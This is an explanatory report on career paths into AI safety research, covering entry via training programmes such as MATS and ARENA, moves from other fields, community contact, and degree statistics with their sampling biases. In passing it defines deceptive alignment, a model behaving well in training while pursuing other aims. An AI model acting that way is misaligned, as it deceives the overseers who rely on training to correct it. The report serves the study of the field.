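# How AI safety researchers entered the field: recorded backgrounds and career paths

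## Who counts as a safety researcher, and what records exist of their careers

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe system as one "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". The field therefore covers deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a chatbot to plan a cyberattack, as well as failures that no one intended. An AI safety researcher is someone whose main work is technical or policy research on preventing such harm.

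*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides the wide range of technical safety research into four areas. Risk assessment means measuring what a system can do and how much damage might follow, for instance by testing how well a model finds security holes in software. Development covers safeguards that engineers build in before release, such as filtering weapons-related text out of the training data. Control means watching a system in use and stepping in when it misbehaves. Societal resilience means preparing for failures that happen despite these measures. According to the paper, all four areas share the aim of making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Work aimed mainly at making AI more powerful is called capabilities work, and the same company often does both safety and capabilities work.

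*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that technical researchers work mostly at major AI companies, universities and independent nonprofits. Others work at government institutes, and some work independently, without an employer, usually on a grant or savings. The frontier labs, which are the companies that train the most capable models, are especially influential. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that companies publish fewer papers on generative AI than universities do, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each receive far more citations for safety and reliability research than the leading academic institutions.

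Nobody keeps a membership list of AI safety researchers. AI ethics, a neighbouring field with a longer record of work on injustice and on harms that AI already causes, has two main conferences, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, took its literature from their proceedings. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to safety, so they started from an existing collection of papers and added work, including preprints, by 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Anyone studying safety researchers' careers must likewise compile a list by hand, and the choice of names partly determines the findings.

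The lists differ most on policy. Bengio and Kankanhalli's group leave policy research out, while *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, an essay on how people enter the field, counts governance as part of AI safety. A political scientist who studies AI regulation is a safety researcher only under the essay's definition, so any tally of researchers' degrees will depend on which definition is used. Employers' names are a poor guide too. *A genealogy of AI safety* maps about 115 organisations and sorts them into seven types, including funders, training bodies and community groups, so a headcount of "safety organisations" includes many people who do no research. The British and American government institutes both dropped the word "Safety" from their names in 2025.

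### The staged funnel

People who run training in the field often picture entry as a funnel or pipeline. Roman, in *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, describes a version with four stages. A person first hears about the risks from a video, a blog, a university group or a friend. They then come to care enough to consider working on the risks, often after a conference or a talk with a careers adviser. Next they acquire the skills, and finally they choose a job. At most stages Roman lists "leaks", where people who might have continued drop out. For example, a viewer finishes a documentary and doesn't know where to learn more, or an applicant gives up after a rejection.

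The skills stage also has an expected order, which a commenter on the over-optimised-pipeline essay sets out for a young would-be researcher. The first step is an introductory course, such as those of the training organisation BlueDot Impact. The second is to apply to the competitive paid programmes, to check whether direct entry is possible. Anyone turned down would then join an easier, unpaid programme such as SPAR or AI Safety Camp before trying the paid ones again, usually while continuing university study. These programmes, often called fellowships, are fixed-term training or research placements, usually with a mentor. MATS, a prominent one, offered 12 weeks in the summer of 2026 with a $15,000 stipend and a budget for computing. The same commenter adds that little research exists on what a typical path looks like. The sequence is advice, and may not match what working researchers did.

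The funnel combines the claim that people pass through the stages in order, from a course to a programme to a job, with the claim that fewer people remain at each stage. Either can be true without the other. In a trade where nearly every apprentice qualifies, the order is strict but hardly anyone drops out. And if people entered AI safety by many different routes, such as from doctorates, banks or software firms, each programme and employer could still turn away most of its applicants.

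Attrition is the easier of the two to document, because programmes and employers count their applicants. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 MATS cohort. About 600 reached the last round and about 120 received offers, a little over 5% of applicants. A commenter on Roman's post mentions 300 to 500 applicants for a single job. These counts don't record whether the 120 had taken a course first. The number of rejections also isn't the number of people who gave up, because someone MATS turns down may apply again, or may apply to six programmes in one spring and be rejected several times without giving up.

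Testing the claim about order requires dated histories of individuals. In a comment on Roman's post, a mid-career grantmaker who had been vaguely aware of AI safety for years described a partly reversed order: they applied for a job after seeing it advertised on LinkedIn, were rejected, and then took the BlueDot course. They were not seeking a research job, so their case doesn't settle the claim for researchers, but a count of applicants would have shown little of this history.

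### Conversion rates and researchers' pasts

Course organisers often report a conversion rate, the share of participants who went on to work in the field. A reader who wants to know about researchers' backgrounds needs the share of researchers who had taken the course.

Take some invented figures. Suppose 1,000 people take an introductory course and 50 of them become safety researchers, in a period when 200 people in all do so. The conversion rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The share of new researchers who took the course is 50 out of 200, or 25%. The same 50 people are on top of both fractions and only the group underneath changes. In general:

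share of new researchers who took the course = conversion rate × (course-takers ÷ new researchers)

With the invented figures, that is 5% × (1,000 ÷ 200) = 25%. The conversion rate alone doesn't determine what share of new researchers took the course. At the same 5% rate, the share would be 100% if only 50 people entered the field in total, and 1% if 5,000 did. If the course quadrupled its intake without producing any more researchers, the conversion rate would drop to 1.25%, but the share would stay at 25%.

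Published figures for course participants who entered the field and for the field's total size are hard to reconcile. In a 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours says that BlueDot has reached over 7,000 people and that almost 1,000 of them, or about 14%, now work full-time in AI safety. The same review puts the whole field at over a thousand full-time people in 2025. Together, these figures would imply that nearly everyone in AI safety had taken BlueDot's courses, which is hard to believe. Probably the two counts use different definitions of an AI safety role, and the field has grown since the earlier count.

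The review cites a survey of several hundred people already in the field, run by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. Over 60% named a particular fieldbuilding project among the main influences on their choice of career. Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people for the field and building what they need. 80,000 Hours counts podcasts, events and grantmaking as fieldbuilding, as well as courses, so the 60% is not the share who took a course.

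Neither kind of share shows that a course caused people to join the field, since some of its graduates would have joined anyway. To allow for this, 80,000 Hours supposes that BlueDot's courses made each of those nearly 1,000 people around 10% more likely to join, and so credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

### Surveys, interviews, alumni data and public profiles

Survey respondents all answer the same questions, so surveys are the natural source for proportions, such as how many researchers had a doctorate or came from software. Their weakness is usually the sample. People choose whether to answer an opt-in survey, and those who do may differ from the group they represent. MATS's survey of alumni from the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 respondents. MATS describes the sample as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni and treats the results as an upper bound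 on the programme's impact. When MATS splits the respondents by cohort, each group has only 4 to 20 people, so one person in the smallest group changes a percentage by 25 points.

MATS counted blank answers as "no", which lowers some figures, while the skew of the sample raises them. It also recorded 94% of one group of 18 as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% as working at a frontier lab. Either the two categories overlap almost completely or there was a sorting error, and in both cases the frontier-lab figures are weak evidence of where alumni work.

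Non-response is a related problem that can outweigh all the others. For example, a survey might go to 300 alumni and get 120 replies, with 108 of the respondents (90%) working in safety. The true share among all 300 could then be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 180 non-respondents work in safety, to 96%, if all of them do. Finding out what the non-respondents do would narrow that range, while more replies from the same sort of people who already responded would not help much.

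Interviews can capture details that a questionnaire misses, such as the order of events, the reasons for a pause, or a year of failed applications. But there are few of them, and interviewers generally find people through acquaintances or an open call, so interviews can show that a path exists but not how common it is. Most also suffer from survivorship bias, because they cover only people who got in and stayed. If every successful researcher interviewed had written a blog, the blog may have helped, or rejected applicants may have written just as many. *New talent is coming to AI safety* is unusual because it draws on 18 experienced professionals who were still trying to enter the field. This sample is also self-selected, since most of them came forward because of an earlier article on the same subject.

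How much survivorship bias matters depends on the question. Finding out what helps people enter the field requires comparing those who entered with applicants who failed. Describing what current researchers did beforehand requires data only on those researchers. A history of everyone who ever entered can leave out failed applicants, but it must include people who joined and then left, whom a sample of current staff omits.

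Programmes hold the best lists. They know whom they admitted and whom they turned away, and they can follow up both. Their alumni data cannot show how many researchers never took a programme, since everyone in the data took one. The published figures also vary with the date and the group. In its call for applicants to the summer 2026 cohort, MATS states that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. After an earlier cohort's extension phase, in spring 2024, MATS found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. These figures can both be accurate, but they give different impressions of how quickly alumni settle.

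Researchers can collect public profiles (CVs, staff pages and LinkedIn entries) for everyone on a list, including people who do not reply to questions. These profiles list degrees and employers with dates, but they rarely record failed applications or when someone first took the risks seriously. An eight-month gap might be illness, travel or full-time study. Job titles at frontier labs often do not distinguish safety work from capabilities work. People also write profiles for future employers and leave out unflattering details.

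Recent entrants are difficult to assess from any record because their careers are not yet complete. In the MATS survey, 83% of the 12 respondents whose latest cohort was 6.1 had published something since the programme, compared with 33% of the 18 from cohort 8.1. The later group may be just as able, but it has had less time to publish. Employment figures have the same problem. In the follow-up to the spring 2024 extension, 33% were pursuing independent research, but it was too early to tell who had settled on independence and who was between applications. The field is young enough that this affects most of its members. 80,000 Hours counted only a few dozen full-time people in 2017. Someone two years into the work has had little opportunity to take a break, change employers or leave, so a sample full of such people will make careers look more direct than they turn out to be.

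## Three accounts of how people enter the field

People who recruit, fund and study AI safety researchers give three accounts of how those researchers entered the field. In the staged account, people enter through courses and mentored programmes, because employers want to hire people whom someone they trust has already watched at work. In the sideways account, people bring skills from other research, engineering or policy work and skip some or all of these stages. In the community account, people choose the field because of years of contact with effective altruism, rationalist writing or a student group before they take either route. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The rationalists are a loose, largely online community centred on the forum LessWrong, where people discuss clear reasoning and the dangers of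 advanced AI.

### Programmes as a long look at a candidate

The best evidence for the staged account comes from employers. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. They described a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, so an organisation with money to hire may still have no room for beginners. Instead, it hires people who need little guidance from the start.

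That quality is hard to judge from an application. Academic references are little help, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers gave most weight to having worked with the candidate themselves, or to praise from a colleague whose standards they knew, ahead of credentials, interviews or publications. In a mentored programme, a known researcher watches someone work for months and can then tell an employer what they are like. MATS concludes that this is why programmes have become hiring pipelines.

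Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, made the same case in a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, titled *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. A fellow leaves with a mentor's reference, a paper, and evidence of having passed a demanding selection process. Without "references from people that are trusted", he said, it is "just very hard to get ahead". He also explained why fast-growing teams still turn most people away. Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, and one person there had 18 direct reports, so a new hire had to justify the extra management and soon be able to lead others. Hiring managers told MATS they had the money and the need to hire, but that applicants fell short.

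The case for taking a course first is weaker. Roman advises people with no experience to try BlueDot, SPAR and ARENA, a training programme in technical skills, before they apply to MATS. Kidd also recommends a BlueDot course, but he said that MATS selection puts little emphasis on breadth of knowledge. He sees the course mainly as a way to keep fellows from starting a project without knowing how it fits into the field. Some mentors would mark down an applicant who had never heard of deceptive alignment, the worry that a model might behave well in training while pursuing other aims, and others would not care. Prior research experience matters more, and he suggested that many people stay in academia through a doctorate. An applicant could evidently get into MATS without a course, though not at first. The MATS pilot had no open applications, and its few participants, including Kidd, were nominated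 from an early version of BlueDot's course.

MATS has an interest in these findings, since it runs a programme of the kind its interviewees praised. It also chose the organisations, calls the result a synthesis of impressions, and doesn't report how many interviewees held each view. Some interviewees said a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted a four-week work trial, which would let them screen four or five times as many people, though those people would produce less research. Both groups cared about how well a programme tests people. If testing is most of what programmes do, then many fellows were already good when they arrived, and the programme did more to make them visible to employers than to train them.

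### Arrivals from other work

Andy Jones of Anthropic gave an early version of the sideways account in *AI safety needs great engineers* (2021), writing that every engineer at the company "was a great software engineer prior to joining AI safety". He traced this to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It was capable enough for people to run safety experiments on a real system, where before they could mostly only predict what might go wrong. The experiments required hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom software, and few people already in AI safety had invested in software engineering, so the labs had to recruit from outside the field.

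Jones's test for a candidate was whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library. He didn't require any course or programme, and he listed even "caring about, and thinking a lot about" AI safety as only nice to have. But he also asked people he met what they thought about AI and the future, and he wanted a nuanced, well-considered answer. Someone who had read about the subject for years would find that easier than a newcomer would, so his evidence also fits the community account a little.

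His remark covers the engineers of one young company. *Shape how AI meets the world*, a more recent recruitment page from Anthropic, reports that about half the technical staff had no prior machine-learning experience and about half have PhDs. The company clearly hires from other fields, but the figures include people who do capabilities work, so they don't show where its safety researchers came from.

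The MATS interviews describe a route that applicant counts do not include, in which engineers at frontier labs move into safety work at the same company. Interviewees distinguished research roles at these labs, in which people try out new safety ideas, from implementation roles, in which people build those ideas into products. An engineer in an implementation role may, for example, have to make a model less likely to give harmful answers without making it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Nobody can practise this outside a frontier lab, and it takes years of industry experience, so the labs fill these roles largely with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. Programme graduates are at a disadvantage for implementation roles, although the labs may consider them for research roles if they have a speciality such as evaluating language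 models.

An engineer who transfers internally in this way enters the field without applying to a safety organisation. It is less clear whether they have become a safety *researcher*. Jones saw no hard line between engineers and researchers at Anthropic in 2021, while the people MATS spoke to four years later described two distinct jobs. If implementation doesn't count as research, internal transfers explain a good deal about who does safety work at the labs but much less about who does safety research.

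Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wants more theorists from other fields to move into alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what humans want. In an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau and colleagues wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, he estimated that all the work on alignment so far came to a few thousand person-years, most of it on a handful of approaches. Because researchers have tried so few approaches, someone with different tools is more likely to find a new one than in a mature field. Irving cited theoretical computer science as a precedent, since a single idea there has sometimes made a seemingly impossible problem easy. He argued that complexity theorists, economists, physicists and cognitive scientists might see structure in the problem that current researchers miss.

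The institute has funded the idea. In 2025 its Alignment Project made grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI, and it offers funding to researchers in fields from computer science to cognitive science. That August, Irving (2025) invited experts in fields such as complexity theory and software verification, "including people who have not worked in the space before", in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a notice on a forum for users of the proof-checking language Lean. All of this concerns who should enter the field. A mathematician who takes a grant may return to mathematics when it ends, and neither the talk nor the notice includes a count of those who stayed.

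A version of the sideways argument also applies to policy work. MATS's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. People learn much of this only by working in or near government. MATS did fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, so its evidence here is thinner.

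### The advice of 38 leaders

A survey of employers supports both accounts, for different jobs. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Benjamin Todd and a colleague surveyed 38 people running leading organisations in the field. When asked how newcomers should build their skills, respondents mentioned BlueDot courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship, which trains people for European AI policy, and then MATS. Fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), ERA in Cambridge and Pivotal came next. These are largely the programmes that believers in the staged funnel would recommend.

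Several respondents added, however, that outside technical AI research, someone talented, or with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI from a single BlueDot course or fellowship to get hired. For policy roles, they said, one to three years of general policy experience would be plenty.

The survey is limited as evidence about careers because 80,000 Hours reports neither a response rate nor the number of people behind each answer, and because it asked leaders what they would advise, which may differ from what their recent hires had done. The people leaders found hardest to hire also included chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI, many of whom would not be researchers. In a smaller exercise, BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently and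 who cared deeply about AI risk. They would accept either years of professional experience or a few impressive projects as proof of ability.

### Years of contact before the choice

Asya Bergal's account starts much earlier than that of employers, who first see candidates when they apply. She works at Coefficient Giving on the team that funds student groups, events and training, and she draws on the funder's career surveys and on life stories she collected. She writes that in her experience deliberate efforts make a large difference to people's career choices, though one might expect those choices to be too chaotic to influence. To explain this, she speculates that many people follow the arguments online for some time in a detached way, then go to a workshop or retreat, meet others at the same point in life, and start to treat a change of career as a real possibility.

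One of her stories is about Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In his first week at university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He then did a master's and a PhD in machine learning to prepare for safety work, and took part in MATS only in early 2023. Someone reading his CV would not learn that he had been preparing for more than seven years, and might take him for a machine-learning student who found a programme and then a job in the field.

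Personal contacts can lead to jobs as well as motivate people to enter the field. Another of Bergal's subjects met someone at a retreat who offered him a teaching post at a machine-learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. The post led to an internship at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that choosing someone he knew was "just so much easier", because he would have to check a stranger from scratch. The article also reports that many prominent researchers say the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were formative in their decision to join the field.

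Bergal's stories call for some caution because her team funds this kind of work, her essay is an appeal for more people to do it, and she approached people she already thought were doing important things. Academics studying the community from outside describe a similar path, which gives her stories some support. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes an imagined computer science undergraduate who joins a student organisation, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and decides to make a career of reducing AI risk. Ahmed and colleagues write that this "approximates a very real personal and professional path". The student is a composite, so the example doesn't show how many researchers entered the field this way.

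The community account probably fits older entrants best. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Students then had few places outside the community to hear the arguments from people who believed them. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" with no shortage of students. Someone starting a doctorate today may have learned about the subject from a lecture or the news.

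The hiring interviews can't show whether programmes or the community matter more. MATS found that employers rely on a trusted colleague's recommendation. That colleague may have supervised the candidate on a programme or known them for five years through a student group. Often both will be true, since some programmes recruit from those groups and programme mentors go to the same retreats as group members.

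### Automation and the junior post

All three accounts describe how people have entered the field so far, but employers expect this to change. The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected demand to fall within two to five years for juniors who mainly carry out technical work that others have planned. AI agents were already building entire software features. Senior engineers got much more out of them because they could spot badly designed code and send it back, while juniors tended to accept what the AI produced, leaving messy code that someone later had to rewrite. Interviewees expected employers to place more value on research taste (a sense of which questions are worth pursuing), strategic judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems.

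At the time, technical employers still most wanted what MATS calls "iterators", people who run experiments quickly within an established line of research. Most of the technical organisations expected "connectors", who open up new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. Kidd himself guessed that managers would be the most sought after within a year or two. He also thought young people had an advantage because they were used to the newest tools, while older professionals had worked in offices that didn't use them.

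If the interviewees are right, fewer people will pass through the last step of the funnel, from programme to junior job, and employers will find experienced people from other fields more attractive. Programmes might then have to run longer or take people who are further along. These forecasts come from people who were hiring under pressure. MATS had not formally checked the predictions in its similar 2024 report, though its informal impression was that they had been right in direction.

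### Overlaps and predictions

The accounts overlap more than their proponents' emphasis suggests. Roman counts university groups as a first stage of the funnel, so a person who spends years in one and then takes a course fits both the staged and the community account. Programmes also recruit people from other careers, so a physicist who joins one has both changed fields and gone through a programme. In its call for the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) asks for "talent that traditional pipelines might overlook", including technical researchers with no machine-learning experience and policy professionals from fields such as national security.

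Other careers would fit only one account. An engineer who moves to a lab's safety team after ten years elsewhere, with no course and no earlier interest in the subject, would support the sideways account. A long-standing forum reader whom a friend hires straight from university would support the community account. A student who first hears of AI risk in an introductory course, then completes a programme and gets a job, would support the staged account. Proponents of the three accounts have not said what they would expect researchers' histories to show, so these predictions are inferences from their arguments.

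| | Staged | Sideways | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior training | A course and a mentored programme before the first safety job | A degree or years of work in another field, with little safety training | Reading, groups and events before any formal training |
| Age at entry | Mostly students and people in their twenties | Widely spread, with many over 30 | Young at first contact, any age at first job |
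| Earlier contact | Recent, sometimes through the course itself | Little before the change of career | Several years before the first programme or job |
| Order of programmes | Course, easier programme, selective programme, job | None, or one short course late on | Irregular, often at a friend's suggestion |
| Later moves | From a programme to a junior post, then to mentoring others | Within one company, or back to the earlier field | Between organisations whose staff already know each other |

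## Fields and degrees before entry

AI safety researchers come from a range of fields and levels of education. Training programmes have admitted people with doctorates and people who had not finished a bachelor's degree, and their participants include physicists, philosophers and software engineers. Most technical entrants can program and know some machine learning, partly because programmes test applicants for these skills. Nearly all the figures on entrants' backgrounds come from the programmes themselves.

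### Degrees at MATS

MATS has released degree figures for three groups, including the 63 participants in its winter 2023–24 cohort. In that cohort, 3% had no college education, 38% had at most a bachelor's degree or were still in college, 30% had at most a master's or were studying for one, and 28% had a PhD or were studying for one. About 6 people (10%) had finished a PhD, and about 12 were still working towards one.

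In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, or 46% of those alumni. Of these, 40% had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. In January 2026 Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that about 20% of MATS fellows had no bachelor's degree, most of them undergraduates, and that about 15% already had a PhD. He didn't say how many people or which cohorts these percentages covered.

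In that order, the share with a PhD goes from 10% to 20% to 15%. But the alumni who answered the 2024 survey took MATS before the winter 2023–24 cohort, so in order of entry the share goes from 20% to 10% to 15%. MATS did not measure the same thing each time, so neither sequence shows a trend.

The winter figures describe people as they arrived. The 2024 survey recorded people's degrees between a few months and more than two years after their programme, by which time some students had graduated. An undergraduate who joined in the summer of 2022 and finished college a year later would fall into the winter method's band for people with a bachelor's degree or still in college. Kidd's method would count the same person as having no bachelor's degree, and the 2024 survey would count them as having one. This probably explains much of the gap between the survey, which shows nobody without a degree,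 and Kidd's figure of a fifth.

The survey also has the non-response problem common to alumni data. About 85 alumni did not reply, and about 14 of the 72 who did had PhDs, so the share of all alumni with a PhD could be anywhere from about 9% to 63%. The extremes are unlikely, but people with settled research careers may well have been more willing to answer questions about their progress.

The most comparable figures are the 10% of the winter cohort who had finished a PhD and Kidd's 15%, since both seem to describe fellows rather than alumni. In a cohort of 63, the difference is about three people.

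### ARENA and a survey of working researchers

ARENA runs a five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning skills for safety work. It reports that four of the 33 participants in its fourth round had a PhD-level qualification or higher. In the sixth round, in September 2025, it counted seven of 27 who had a technical PhD or were working on one. In the round that began in January 2026, ARENA reports that seven of the 29 participants had or were working on a technical PhD, twelve a master's and nine a bachelor's, which leaves one person unaccounted for.

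The makeup of groups this small can change a lot between rounds. ARENA had one current undergraduate in its fifth round, four in its sixth and one in its seventh. Comparing only the fifth and sixth might have suggested that the field was recruiting younger students.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about research with human subjects. Doctorates were much more common in this sample, where 41 people had finished a PhD and 22 were working on one, together about two-thirds of the total. Another 17 had or were taking a master's degree, and 13 a bachelor's.

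How Bo and colleagues found respondents explains at least part of the difference. They recruited mainly from attendees of an academic conference and contacted people who had, for example, published a paper or held a senior position. Of the 93 respondents, 66 worked or studied at universities and only 7 worked in industry. A sample from frontier labs might look quite different. The sample also includes ethics researchers, whom a narrower definition of AI safety would leave out.

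| Group | People | PhD finished | PhD finished or under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS cohort, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 10% | 28% |
| MATS alumni surveyed in 2024 | 72 | 20% | Not reported |
| MATS fellows, as described on The Cognitive Revolution | Not given | About 15% | Not given |
| ARENA, fourth round | 33 | 12% | Not reported |
| ARENA, sixth round | 27 | Not reported | 26% |
| ARENA, seventh round | 29 | Not reported | 24% |
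| Bo and colleagues, safety and ethics researchers | 93 | 44% | 68% |

Not all the PhDs in these figures came before entry into the field. Someone writing a thesis on how to detect deception in language models is already doing safety research as their job. Besides running the survey, Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers, including a student with six years' experience. A table of degrees doesn't distinguish that student from a physicist who finished a doctorate before moving into AI safety.

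### Subjects and earlier jobs

Records of what people studied are scarcer than records of their education level. Bo and colleagues' tables on their respondents cover education level, region, sector, role and years of experience, but not degree subject or previous occupation. They also asked respondents to write in their specific discipline, with "model evaluation" and "policy" among the examples, but this describes current work. MATS's figures also give degree level but not subject.

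The Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays people to do safety research for four months with a mentor from Anthropic, has had more than 200 participants since early 2025. Anthropic says that successful fellows have come from "physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity, and other quantitative backgrounds", but does not say how many came from each field.

ARENA's figures are more useful for studying earlier jobs. Its sixth round included six software engineers, three data scientists, a cybersecurity practitioner and five people listed as "other", some of them from fields such as medical technology and management consulting. The round also included seven undergraduate or master's students, four current or recent doctoral students and one person already working on alignment. Slightly more than half the group came from jobs outside safety, which fits the sideways account of entry, but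 they were also taking a course, which fits the staged account.

ARENA counted 29 participants in its seventh round, including seven software engineers with at least a year's professional experience and 13 students or recent doctoral graduates. Mid-career software engineers hoping to change fields therefore made up at most about a quarter of the round, although ARENA describes them as a "large proportion" of it.

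The widest range of subjects appears at PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. PrincInt, or Principles of Intelligence, is its current name. Its founders thought that people who study brains, ecosystems or economies might know useful things about how intelligent systems behave, so they recruited researchers from those fields. For the first fellowship, in the summer of 2022, PIBBSS gives approximate backgrounds for its 20 fellows:

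- about five from philosophy, including the philosophy of science
- about four from physics and the study of complex systems
- about four from neuroscience and computational cognitive science
- about three from biology
- about two from economics
- one each from chemistry and computational social science

No category covers computer science. PIBBSS sought out this mix of backgrounds, so the mix doesn't show how common philosophers or neuroscientists are among safety researchers. It does show that such people could be recruited, which the organisers had doubted. PIBBSS believed the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 of the 20 fellows, since many of them had known little or nothing about AI risk, but thought it was too early to say how many would stay in the field.

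Some of these fellows were trying to apply ideas from their own subjects, such as evolutionary biology, to the way engineers train current AI models. PIBBSS found that they would have benefited from knowing more machine learning, and that its own teaching had not filled the gap. It planned to give more weight to machine-learning experience when choosing people for such projects. In a later review, PIBBSS reported that the 2024 fellows were more senior on average than those of 2023 and worked more with current machine-learning systems. PrincInt's *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* (2026) still asks for researchers from fields beyond computing, including neuroscience, evolutionary biology, mathematics and philosophy.

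Programming is the closest thing technical entrants have to shared training. ARENA gives applicants a coding test and then an interview. For its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS paid an outside company to test some applicants' general programming ability. Of those it accepted, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. A perfect score didn't guarantee a place. Two mentors accounted for most of the lower-scoring people who got in, so the importance of coding depended on the project.

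Specialist safety knowledge is less common on arrival. Before ARENA's seventh round, participants rated their grasp of neural-network fundamentals at 6.2 out of 10 on average, but only 3.7 for mechanistic interpretability (working out what the parts of a model do). These ratings suggest that the typical participant arrives as a competent programmer with some machine learning and learns safety-specific techniques later, though they are self-ratings and ARENA looks for people with this profile.

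### Policy entrants

The programming tests provide little information about people who enter through policy. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, 25 respondents worked mainly on governance, a category that covered policy, law and economics. Ten more did philosophical or conceptual work. The published table of education levels combines these groups with the technical researchers, so it can't show whether doctorates are rarer in policy.

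Policy fellowships publish fellows' biographies rather than totals by field or degree. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had twelve fellows in its first programme, in 2024. One was a doctoral student in public affairs who, according to IAPS, had worked for more than a decade as a foreign affairs analyst for the US government. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a law graduate who served in the Air Force and a technical researcher with a PhD in bioengineering, among others. These cases show that fellows' backgrounds vary, but they are too few to show what is typical.

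Policy researchers may have technical degrees, as the bioengineer does. Some of the MATS alumni surveyed in 2024 were considering a move into governance, and one of them thought governance had too little technical knowledge. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Summer Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up* says that its fellows came from a variety of disciplines and that some "ventured into entirely new intellectual territory" for their projects.

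People from law and political theory seem to enter the field mainly through this side. PIBBSS tried to recruit legal and political theorists for its 2022 fellowship and concluded that it had done badly, although it attracted many philosophers and physicists.

### Whether a PhD is needed

Kidd, who has a PhD in physics, wrote in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, "I do not believe that a PhD is necessary to do AI safety research." But on The Cognitive Revolution he recommended a doctorate to many people, because those who come to MATS with research experience "do so much better on average". The two views are compatible if research experience is what matters and a PhD is one way to get it.

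PIBBSS also noticed in 2022 that fellows with little research experience had a harder time and needed more structure, so its organisers became less likely to accept people without graduate-level experience or its equivalent. They called this a small change of mind and still thought some junior people worth admitting. For its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS said its ideal applicant had postgraduate-level research experience, but that some mentors would accept engineering experience instead. Neither organisation has published a comparison of how fellows with and without such experience performed, so this part of the case for a PhD depends on the organisers' impressions.

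There is also a practical argument for a doctorate. Kidd estimates that only 2,000 to 4,000 people work in the field full time, so applicants rejected by the best-known programmes have few other places to go. He suggests that many of them would do best to build their skills in a computer science PhD or an ordinary technology job. He adds that this can be "deeply unsatisfying" for people who, like him, expect very powerful AI soon. Those who think the most important safety work must happen before they could finish a doctorate have a strong reason not to start one.

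Anthropic tells applicants to its fellowship that they need no PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers, and that it cares more about whether they can carry out research. On its general recruitment page, it says that many of its staff never went to college. It also says that all its papers have engineers among their authors, often as first author. Some of those engineers may be among the half of the technical staff with PhDs, which makes their authorship weaker evidence that people can do research there without one.

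ARENA's experience with undergraduates suggests the same. Undergraduates did unusually well in the selection for its sixth round, and the organisers were pleased with the four they admitted. ARENA concluded that "formal academic seniority need not be seen as a barrier". But its course teaches skills, and succeeding at it is easier than running a research project.

MATS mentors assessed 56 participants in the winter 2023–24 cohort and judged that 77% of them, about 43 people, could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year. Only about 18 people in the whole cohort had a PhD or were studying for one, so at least 25 of those 43 were outside that group. If the mentors were right, a doctorate isn't necessary for producing research at that level. But these ratings were predictions by people who had chosen the participants.

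The ratings are also weak evidence about whether an ordinary graduate should skip a PhD. MATS accepted 15% of applicants that winter, and those without research experience would usually have needed another strength to get in, such as exceptional programming or an impressive independent project. People with and without doctorates might therefore do equally well in the programme, even if a PhD would have helped most of the rejected applicants.

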